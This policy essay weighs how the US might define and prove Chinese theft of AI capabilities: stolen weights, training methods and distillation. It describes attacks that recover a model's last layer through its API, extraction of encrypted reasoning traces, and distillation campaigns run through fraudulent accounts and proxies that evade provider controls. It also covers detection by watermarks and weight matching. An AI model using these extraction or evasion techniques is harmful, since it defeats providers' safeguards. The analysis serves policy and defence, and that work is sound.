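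Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback and hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Z.AI and Moonshot are both independent, so their difficulties fit the prediction, though it is too early to tell whether those difficulties are temporary.

### Comparing the three

The available evidence supports treating weight theft as more serious than distillation. Stealing Fable 5's weights would have given the thief the model itself, while a distiller gets an incomplete version of some of its skills and still has to do most of the training. The difference is smallest when the taker's own model is already nearly as capable and the taker wants one narrow skill.

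Ranking weights above training secrets is harder. A government or criminal group with few chips would much rather have the weights, since it could not use a training method. A large laboratory might prefer the method, because the method could improve several generations of models, while a stolen model soon becomes outdated. A red line that protected only weights would therefore leave out some thefts that could do as much damage over time.

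| | Weight theft | Theft of a training method | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, once the thief has the hardware running | Months, because the taker must train a new model | Weeks to collect answers, then further training |
| Completeness | The entire current model | No model, but a gain in each later one | The skills that the prompts covered, usually below the teacher's level |
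| Durability | Loses value as better models appear | Lasts until others find the method or a better one; about three months to a year for a threefold gain | Fades as teachers improve, unless the taker collects new answers |
| Remaining needs | Chips to run the model | Training chips, data and engineers | A capable model to improve, training chips, engineers and continued access |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the copy | Nobody can make the taker forget | The taker keeps stored answers, but the owner can restrict new ones |

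## Cases that fit more than one category

Some real incidents involve a combination of weights, training methods and model outputs. Customers have recovered weights through a paid interface, and intruders have accessed a laboratory's code but not its models. A red line has to make clear whether it covers such cases, because a rival who wants to get around it will look for gaps.

The three proposed tests, for a break-in, for fraudulent access and for a large loss of capability, often give different answers.

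### Weights recovered through an API

A paying customer could once work out part of a commercial model's weights from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

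$$\text{scores}=W\,g(p)$$

Here $g(p)$ is the list of numbers that the rest of the model computes from a prompt $p$, and $W$ holds the last layer's weights. The last layer simply multiplies the two, so the probabilities the API returned carried information about $W$. The researchers could recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates that an outsider cannot undo. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they stopped once they knew the layer's width, and estimated that recovering its weights would cost under $2,000.

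One layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues also tried their method on an open model with 65 billion parameters, whose last layer uses one matrix multiplication to turn 8,192 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens. That layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The earlier layers are not plain multiplications, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extract them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer alone.

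OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), commercial APIs typically return probabilities for at most 20 tokens at a time. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a model's ability to grade answers, still cites the 2024 result as its example of recovering a language model's weights through an API. It treats recovering internal components as a threat mainly to models on phones and other devices an attacker can hold.

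Researchers disagree on how to classify the attack. *JudgeStealer* separates copying what a model does from recovering its components. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) treats both distillation and the recovery of weights as methods of "model extraction". A government that used that term in its red line would forbid both, perhaps unintentionally.

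A customer who recovers one layer without an intrusion crosses the line if the break-in test protects "weights" in general, but not if it requires an intrusion. The fraud test is clearer. These researchers did not cross the line because they used their own accounts with permission, but a competitor who did the same through false accounts would have. Under the loss-of-capability test there is nothing to punish, because 0.4% of a model cannot answer prompts.

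### Hidden reasoning that customers could read

Reasoning traces are harder to classify because the leading companies send them to customers in encrypted form. Customers pay for the traces but cannot read them. Their software stores the encrypted text and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue its work.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., August 2026) showed that ordinary customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could recover these traces in readable form. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported it to the companies, but in August researchers at the security firm Xint found another flaw in OpenAI's service. They could still move one model's trace to another OpenAI model, which would then reveal it (Becker, 2026, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*). OpenAI paid them $6,000 and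 fixed the flaw on 23 October. Xint did not report training a model on the traces (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

Others had already made a serious attempt to obtain the traces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed a campaign on 1 July. The company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but published no evidence for this.

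The campaign, which OpenAI disclosed on 30 September, weakens Sokhansanj's argument. He made it before there was public evidence that distillers were obtaining hidden traces.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators "did not break our encryption" or get into a database, and describes the offence as a violation of the company's terms of service. By that account, the case does not meet the break-in test. But OpenAI encrypted the traces so that customers could not read them, and these customers read them anyway. Prosecutors might also find this case easier to bring under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than ordinary distillation, because OpenAI had put up a technical barrier as well as a contract.

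Customers also have a reasonable case. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. A customer who reads text they have paid for is not obviously stealing it, though that defence doesn't help a competitor who collects the text in bulk to train a rival model.

Whether the campaign meets the fraud test depends on what counts as fraud. If fraud means lying about who you are, the answer depends on who the 15,000 users were and what they told OpenAI. Fedasiuk's description also includes systematically getting around security controls, which would cover the campaign even if every account was genuine. A White House memo that ASIS International quotes lists both kinds of conduct: the use of proxy accounts "to evade detection" and jailbreaking "to expose proprietary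 information".

Student models do seem to learn more from the traces than from answers alone. O'Shei summarises an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers, who had only GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries and trained a separate model to guess the reasoning behind them. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on answers alone, and 76.0% with the guessed reasoning. Real traces might help more, but results from such a small student are weak evidence of what Moonshot could have gained.

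The supply of extracted reasoning may also have nearly ended. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Intruders who take no weights

On 25 July 2026, while that campaign was growing, researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's internal code. According to their write-up, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they reached the code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They believe the same ChatGPT accounts could also have led them to employees' emails and messages.

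They say they wanted to prove their access without learning anything sensitive, so they proposed a harmless change to the code and stopped there. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report. It later paid them $6,500 for the flaw on its own side, but noted that its rules had excluded another part of their testing.

A weights-only line would not cover this breach, but a line against any hack would. The fraud test would also cover it, because the researchers used other people's accounts. The loss-of-capability test would not, because they took nothing. If a foreign intelligence service had used the same access to copy OpenAI's training code, only the result of the loss-of-capability test would change.

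A line against every hack would also be crossed fairly often. In 2023 an intruder read OpenAI's internal discussions but did not reach its source code. OpenAI did not notify law enforcement, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners (Paganini, 2024, *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*). In May 2026 attackers infected two employees' devices with malicious software and stole credentials that opened a limited part of the company's internal code (Daily Security Review, *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*). A government that had promised to answer every hack by a foreign state would have had to find out who was behind both breaches, including the one OpenAI had not reported to the authorities.

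### Linwei Ding and the engineer who only remembers

Linwei Ding worked at Google from 2019 to 2023 and, without hacking anything, took documents that his job allowed him to see. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. A San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) reports that he was secretly working for two Chinese companies and that each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

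The documents described Google's AI supercomputers and data centres, so they were neither weights nor, strictly speaking, training methods. Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports.

A red line limited to weights doesn't cover data-centre designs, and one limited to hacking or fraud doesn't cover an employee with a valid login unless the government explicitly includes insiders. Ding deceived Google about his other work, but he didn't need a false identity to open the files. The Justice Department said that he "abused his privileged access", according to The Washington Times (2026), which implies that his access was authorised.

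Under the loss-of-capability test, the answer depends on what the Chinese companies gained. The verdict doesn't establish that, because prosecutors charged Ding with trying to benefit the Chinese government and did not have to show that anyone had built a better computer.

If one of Ding's colleagues had resigned, copied nothing, and joined the same Chinese start-up, the start-up might have gained nearly as much. While still at Google, Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate its AI supercomputing products. He was boasting about his expertise, and a colleague with the same expertise could have made the claim honestly. The colleague would have done nothing wrong under the break-in and fraud tests, but a strict loss-of-capability test would require the United States to treat the job change as a hostile act if the country lost enough capability as a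 result.

### Data and models at second hand

Laboratories can also buy transcripts from the grey-market resellers that Uren describes. The September 2026 advisory by American security agencies covers grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A laboratory that only buys transcripts has not broken in, and it has crossed the fraud line only if that line includes buyers who know where the transcripts came from.

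Some logs are free because software developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents. These records can include the encrypted reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and recovered 315,320 reasoning traces from them before the companies fixed the flaw. Someone who did this for distillation would never have sent a prompt to the model that produced the reasoning, so a company watching that model for suspicious customers might have seen nothing. The original users had paid for their sessions and posted them openly, many without knowing what the encrypted part contained.

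Distillation can also happen in a chain. Suppose Laboratory A uses thousands of false accounts to distil Claude and releases the resulting model for anyone to download. Laboratory B then distils that model. Laboratory A has crossed the fraud line, but Laboratory B has only used a free model in an ordinary way.

To apply the loss-of-capability test to Laboratory B, the government would have to separate what came from Claude from what A's engineers had added. Lambert thinks such questions are getting harder to answer, because the best openly released models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and a laboratory that uses them doesn't need Claude or GPT. B couldn't separate the two contributions either, so it couldn't know whether it had crossed the line.

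### How the tests apply

| Case | Break-in test | Fraud test | Loss-of-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of weights recovered through an API | Not crossed, unless the line covers any weights however obtained | Not crossed with an honest account | Not crossed |
| Mass collection of hidden reasoning traces | Depends on whether tricking the service counts as breaking in | Crossed if evading security controls is enough | Crossed if the traces improved a rival's model substantially |
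| Hacktron's breach of OpenAI | Crossed if the line covers any hack, but not if it covers only weights | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Ding's copying of Google's files | Not crossed, unless the line names insiders | Not crossed, unless the line names insiders | Depends on what the Chinese companies gained |
| An engineer who changes jobs and copies nothing | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed if the loss is large |
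| Buying other people's transcripts | Not crossed | Crossed only if the line covers buyers who know the source | Crossed if the loss is large |
| Distilling a free model whose developer covertly distilled an American one | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed if the loss is large, though nobody can say how much of it came from the American model |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from loose wording, and careful drafting could remove it. A weights line could protect only "a working copy of a model", which would exclude a single layer. It could also cover insiders explicitly, which most supporters of any of the three tests would presumably want after the Ding case. For a fraud line, the drafter could specify whether it covers customers who use genuine accounts to defeat a security control, and whether someone who buys transcripts violates it only if they know the transcripts came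 from false accounts.

Better wording would help most with the reasoning traces. Sokhansanj already treats hidden traces as something a laboratory withholds, Fedasiuk objects to evading security controls, and Khawam objects to the loss. All three could support a clause against extracting what a company has encrypted, though they might still disagree about the penalty.

Better wording would not settle other disagreements. Suppose a foreign intelligence service did exactly what Hacktron did and left with nothing. Supporters of a line against hacking would want to retaliate, because a service that gets away with a failed attempt will probably try again. The loss-of-capability test would give no reason to retaliate. The engineer who changes jobs and Laboratory B present the opposite problem, since each may cause the United States a large loss without having deceived or robbed anyone. Whether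 to punish them depends on whether a red line should protect the American lead or punish wrongdoing. A government could require both a wrong and a loss before it retaliated, but that is also a choice of principle, and it would leave the intelligence service, the engineer and Laboratory B all unpunished.

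## Proving what was taken and by whom

Even a carefully worded red line requires a state to show that someone crossed it. The state has to establish what a rival took (weights, a training method or a model's answers), which company took it, and what part a government played. Proving one of these often does little to prove the others. A provider can use its logs to show that someone collected a million answers without being able to show who did, and identifying the company doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing ordered it.

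### The case against DeepSeek

The accusations against DeepSeek began with traffic that Microsoft's researchers saw in autumn 2024, when people were drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI. Those people were certainly collecting answers, but the researchers believed only that they might be linked to DeepSeek, and nobody claimed to know what they had done with the data.

In January 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to the US president, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not detail that evidence, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025). OpenAI, which held the logs, was more cautious in public, saying it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

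OpenAI dropped most of that caution in a memo to the House select committee on China, dated 12 February 2026. It wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation, as The Sunday Guardian reported. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using the answers to train the next generation of R1. If OpenAI is right, the memo identifies both the company and the purpose. But the passages quoted in the press describe the evidence without presenting it, so outsiders cannot check them.

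Eleven days later Anthropic explained more of its method. It attributed to DeepSeek over 150,000 exchanges from accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic then used metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the laboratory. DeepSeek had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

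By April 2026 some people in Washington were treating the original accusation as settled. Mahmood's written testimony to the same House committee stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack in early 2025 to create R1. The February disclosures do not establish that. OpenAI's memo was about R1's successors, and Anthropic did not tie its 150,000 exchanges to any particular DeepSeek model. The public case about R1 still rested on Microsoft's observations and whatever evidence Sacks had seen.

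DeepSeek has answered the accusation about R1, mostly in its scientific writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the company trained V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add AI-generated text. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. During peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

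Two outside researchers found the rebuttal fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

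The denial covers only the text DeepSeek used for V3-Base and the reasoning examples it used for R1. It does not cover V3's fine-tuning data on subjects other than reasoning, which R1 also learned from. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses, found that DeepSeek had not fully explained how it acquired the data it used to develop R1 from V3. Because the denial comes from a paper about a model from January 2025, it also does not cover what the company is accused of doing in 2026.

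### Checking the September advisory

The US government's most detailed public accusation is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, and listed which models and skills each company had targeted. For DeepSeek, the skills included legal work, acting as an agent, and writing from drafts of reasoning.

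The NSA, CISA and FBI also described techniques that earlier accusers had mostly left out. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the answers they received for signs of tampering by the provider. According to the agencies, MiniMax even tried to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to treat itself as a MiniMax product.

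Chen and Li (2026) complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. They write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but their complaint is largely fair in the case of DeepSeek. The agencies do not explain how they traced the activity to the company, or how they know which of its models the answers helped to train. The agencies may be protecting their sources, as intelligence agencies usually do, but an ally or a court would still have to judge the claim without that information.

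Outsiders can at least check the dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025), before most of the twelve models existed.

| Models on the advisory's DeepSeek list | Released | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
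|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Not names OpenAI used; the closest are GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1 mini and nano (April 2025) | One at most | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Only just |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
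| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released further versions of V3 later that year. That would explain the models up to May. For Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stated period must also be wrong.

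The MiniMax entry has the same problem. The agencies listed Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax distilled to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Here too, a later version might have benefited.

These look like drafting errors, perhaps from merging records that covered a longer period, and they don't show that either company is innocent. But to prove that DeepSeek distilled R1 from American models, the agencies would have to connect particular answers to a particular training run. A list with these dates can't do that, and Beijing can easily quote the errors.

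Moonshot's list has a different flaw. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model, even commercially. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account, so distilling it would break no access rule. Yet the agencies list it alongside models whose "restricted proprietary functionalities" they accuse Chinese companies of extracting. A Chinese laboratory that read the advisory to find out which conduct Washington objects to would wrongly conclude that Washington objects to distilling openly licensed models.

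### Traffic logs and training runs

The wider evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, whose estimates have grown quickly. Anthropic used several kinds of evidence for its February 2026 count of 16 million exchanges. It identified Moonshot partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the timing with the company's public product plans.

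In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic attributed over 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba alone. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

In September, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave exchange counts for five of them. The counts cover periods of different lengths, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, so comparing the totals directly is misleading. Dividing each total by the number of days it covers gives a fairer comparison.

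| Laboratory | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek ranks third by total exchanges and second by daily average, although the two weeks Anthropic chose may have been unusually busy. Anthropic now attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek, about eighty times the February figure, so Sokhansanj's observation that the company had attributed relatively few is out of date.

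The number of exchanges with a model can overstate the number of training examples taken from it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A relayed exchange became training material only if the company saved it and trained on it. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them.

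An American provider normally has to infer from the kind of prompts it received what a laboratory did with the answers. Thousands of near-identical requests for step-by-step reasoning are hard to explain except as an attempt to collect training data, but they don't show that anyone used the answers.

A few laboratories made distillation much easier to infer by asking Claude to help with the training itself. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Z.AI sent captured reasoning traces back to Claude 770,609 times in ten days to have them cleaned up, and also used Claude to score and filter training data. Because these prompts describe the training, they are far better evidence than a large number of requests alone, but they don't show how much Claude contributed to the finished model.

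Anthropic's confidence varies from case to case. It states as fact that Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows which versions benefited. It says Z.AI "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training pipeline. It also states as fact that Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data, and is unsure only whether Xiaomi had offered a free trial of its model for that purpose.

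Identifying the company is also harder than it looks from the totals. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators therefore can't tell whose request an account carried from its pool alone, and have to rely on each request's contents and metadata. SenseTime is even harder to identify from account records, because part of its data came from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

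Anthropic accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to resell access to American models. The company offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect customers' exchanges with the models. The selection is suggestive, but the alleged hidden ownership is stronger evidence, because a reseller might offer the same models simply because its customers can easily get Chinese ones elsewhere.

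Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and controls the logs that would prove or disprove its claims. EconoTimes reports that, by Anthropic's own figure, its filters might block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Out of 100 million harmless requests, that could still mean up to 100,000 blocked by mistake. A single blocked request is therefore very weak evidence, and a serious accusation has to rest on many consistent signs.

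### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for a probability of 55–80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they saw a 20–45% chance that the government did not know.

Awareness is also a weak accusation, because a government can learn of a distillation campaign from the newspaper, as anyone could from January 2025. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were specific about technique but cautious about the state's role, and warns readers not to treat awareness as direction. Awareness alone would not make the Chinese state legally responsible for what the companies did.

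Some of Anthropic's own findings are evidence against close government direction of the campaigns. Moonshot forwarded to Claude a user's surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including cameras outside Chinese army facilities. Anthropic thinks the user was probably affiliated with the army and believed they were using Kimi. Another Moonshot customer exposed live passwords and internal code from major Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. A government in close control of these campaigns would be very unlikely to let the companies send police and military material to an American competitor. It might still have encouraged distillation in general without knowing how the companies went about it.

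China's commerce ministry said the advisory's allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusations. In the remarks Chen and Li report, the spokesperson did not address the false accounts or what the government itself knew. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. The dispute is therefore about both whether the conduct happened and whether it was wrong.

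### Testing the finished model for distillation

An investigator can examine the suspect model instead of relying on the accuser's logs. A model trained on another model's outputs tends to pick up that model's phrasing, its usual format for answers, and some of its mistakes. If a rival's model identifies itself as ChatGPT, people will naturally suspect that it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Resemblance shows that a model was trained on another model's text, but it is unreliable evidence of how the developer got that text. People have posted vast numbers of AI-written answers online, and any developer that collects web pages will collect some of them. If V3-Base resembles an OpenAI model, the pages that DeepSeek describes could explain it even if no one at DeepSeek ever sent OpenAI a prompt.

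Suppose a stylistic test catches 80% of distilled models and also flags 20% of models that nobody distilled. Suppose too that an investigator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a given model is distilled. Of 100 such models, 30 are distilled, and the test flags 24 of them. Of the other 70, it wrongly flags 14. So a flagged model is distilled in 24 cases out of 38:

$$P(\text{distilled}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 63\%$$

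That is higher than the 30% the investigator began with, but more than a third of the accusations would be false. The final estimate also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 10% would end at 31%, and someone who began at 60% would end at 86%. American and Chinese officials could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the model was probably distilled.

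A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates and also flagged the model, confidence would rise from 63% to 87%. Two stylistic tests would not be independent, because the same AI-written web pages could mislead both. Lowering the first test's false alarm rate could raise confidence further. With the other numbers unchanged, the rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.8% to give 95% confidence.

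The confidence needed depends on the penalty. The Entity List requires only "reasonable cause to believe", a fairly low standard, and a 63% result might meet it when combined with suspicious traffic. That result falls far short of the "clear and convincing evidence" that international courts tend to look for. Even Khawam, who wants sanctions, wrote in Just Security that each step depends on the government's ability to build an evidentiary record.

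Researchers have tried to reduce the error rates, in one approach by comparing the suspect model with its base model from before the distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) used this comparison to try to identify the true teacher among several candidates. This should remove some of the confusion caused by web text, because whatever the base model absorbed from web pages is also in the reference. The investigator needs a copy of the base model, which DeepSeek has published for R1 but many companies don't release.

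Clean test cases are hard to find. The researchers in the same study suspected that most leading models had already been distilled from one another, so they mainly paired teachers and students from different American companies, where legal constraints make earlier distillation less likely. They kept 19 students, all of which had improved through distillation. When they did not know which prompts a distiller had used, they had to substitute questions from two existing collections.

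*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) tests for distillation by examining how a model divides work among its sub-networks. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. A student model trained on a teacher's outputs may inherit the teacher's pattern of choices. Outsiders can't see those choices in a closed model, so the researchers trained a stand-in on each closed model's answers and compared the stand-ins. With DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, they distinguished distilled students from other models with 100% accuracy on every set of tasks.

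That result is impressive, but the students were small and the researchers had distilled them from a single known teacher. A real suspect might have learned from four American models, its developer's own data and a lot of web text. A perfect score also needs to come from many trials before it can support an accusation. A test that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have an actual false alarm rate of about 3%, which is too high for 95% confidence in the example above.

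Watermarks are more promising because the teacher's owner can prepare the evidence in advance. A secret key and the last few tokens slightly influence which token the teacher model generates next. Readers don't notice this, but a student model trained on enough of the text can acquire the same slight bias, which someone with the key can test for.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 24 student designs with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters, training 50 students of each design for every watermark setting, or 1,200 in all. The researchers measured detection at false alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. If a test caught 80% of distilled models at the 0.1% rate, the investigator who began 30% sure would end 99.7% sure. The researchers also argue that a student can evade detection only by giving up the capability that made distillation worthwhile. However, they relied on statistical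 theory for the false alarm rates with their standard teacher, and measured the rates directly only for three other teachers.

A watermark cannot help detect training on answers that the owner gave out before it started watermarking, so it cannot be used for the original R1. The mark also survives copying, so if customers post watermarked answers online or resellers sell them, a laboratory that never queried the teacher could end up with the mark in its model. An owner could narrow this down with a separate key for accounts it already suspects. A match would then connect the student to those accounts, though the laboratory might still have bought the transcripts from whoever ran them.

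### Matching stolen weights

Weight theft is much easier to prove if the investigator can examine the suspect's weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who train the same design on the same data still end up with very different weights. A copied file matches the original number for number. If the thief trains the copy further, most of the numbers usually shift only slightly, so the match is still detectable.

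Suppose a weight comparison catches 90% of stolen models and wrongly matches an innocent one only once in a million times. Suppose also that before the test the investigator gives theft only a 1% chance. Out of a million such suspects, 10,000 have stolen weights, and the test finds 9,000 of them. Among the other 990,000 it makes about one mistake:

$$P(\text{stolen}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.000001\times0.99}\approx 99.99\%$$

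An investigator with a starting estimate of only 0.1% would still reach 99.9% after a match, so officials on either side would have little room to argue from different assumptions.

The false alarm rate in this example assumes that matches have no innocent explanation, but some do. Many companies build on the same freely released models, and two descendants of one Qwen model will resemble each other. An accuser would have to show that the matching weights came from a model it had never published.

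Getting the suspect's weights may be the larger obstacle. DeepSeek publishes its own, but a company that had stolen a rival's weights would have good reason to keep them on private servers. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's last layer through its API, and investigators might use the same method to compare at least that layer, unless the thief had retrained it or restricted what the API returns. A government that used a stolen model only for its own intelligence work would not offer an API.

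A match also doesn't show who stole the weights. The company running the model might have hired the hackers, received the file from an intelligence service, or bought it from criminals. The test proves that the company has the weights, but identifying the thief still takes ordinary investigation of the intrusion or the insider.

### Why a stolen method may leave no trace

These tests look for the owner's weights, or the influence of its text, in the rival's model. A company that steals a training method does its own training run on its own data, which produces new weights, so a weight comparison finds no match. Because the company never trained on the owner's answers, tests of style, fingerprints and watermarks find nothing either.

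DeepSeek, for example, published its approach to reinforcement learning in January 2025, and other researchers widely adopted it. Sun told Scientific American that it might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year. If a rival had stolen the method a few months before publication, the rival's model would probably have looked much like those that others built after reading the paper.

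A rival sometimes reveals a method by describing it in a paper or releasing the code. It can then say that its own engineers thought of the method, which may well be true, since laboratories often reach the same idea within months of each other. The accuser needs evidence from before the training run, such as a record of an intrusion, a witness or copied files like Linwei Ding's. If an engineer left with the idea only in their head, the accuser might have no evidence except the date the engineer changed jobs.

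## How an unclear threshold affects credibility

American officials can know exactly what a laboratory did and still disagree about whether it crossed a red line. Suppose nobody disputes that a Chinese company bought two million old transcripts from a reseller. If the US has threatened to punish "AI theft" without defining it, officials have to decide afterwards whether the purchase counts, and the company has to guess what they will decide before it buys.

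### Why states look for simple lines

Schelling (1980) begins his explanation with bargaining, asking in *The Strategy of Conflict* why negotiators so often settle on round numbers, equal shares, rivers and old boundaries. In most negotiations, each side would give up a little more rather than have no deal, and each suspects this of the other. They need a stopping place from which neither expects the other to retreat. An outcome that stands out from nearby alternatives, even for an arbitrary reason, can provide one. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

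Someone who has demanded 60% of a sum can drop to 50% and hold firm there, but if they drop to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep conceding. The only argument for stopping at a focal point such as 50% may be "If not here, where?", and that argument doesn't work for 49%.

Limits in war work similarly. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Both sides could understand "no gas" without negotiating its details. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

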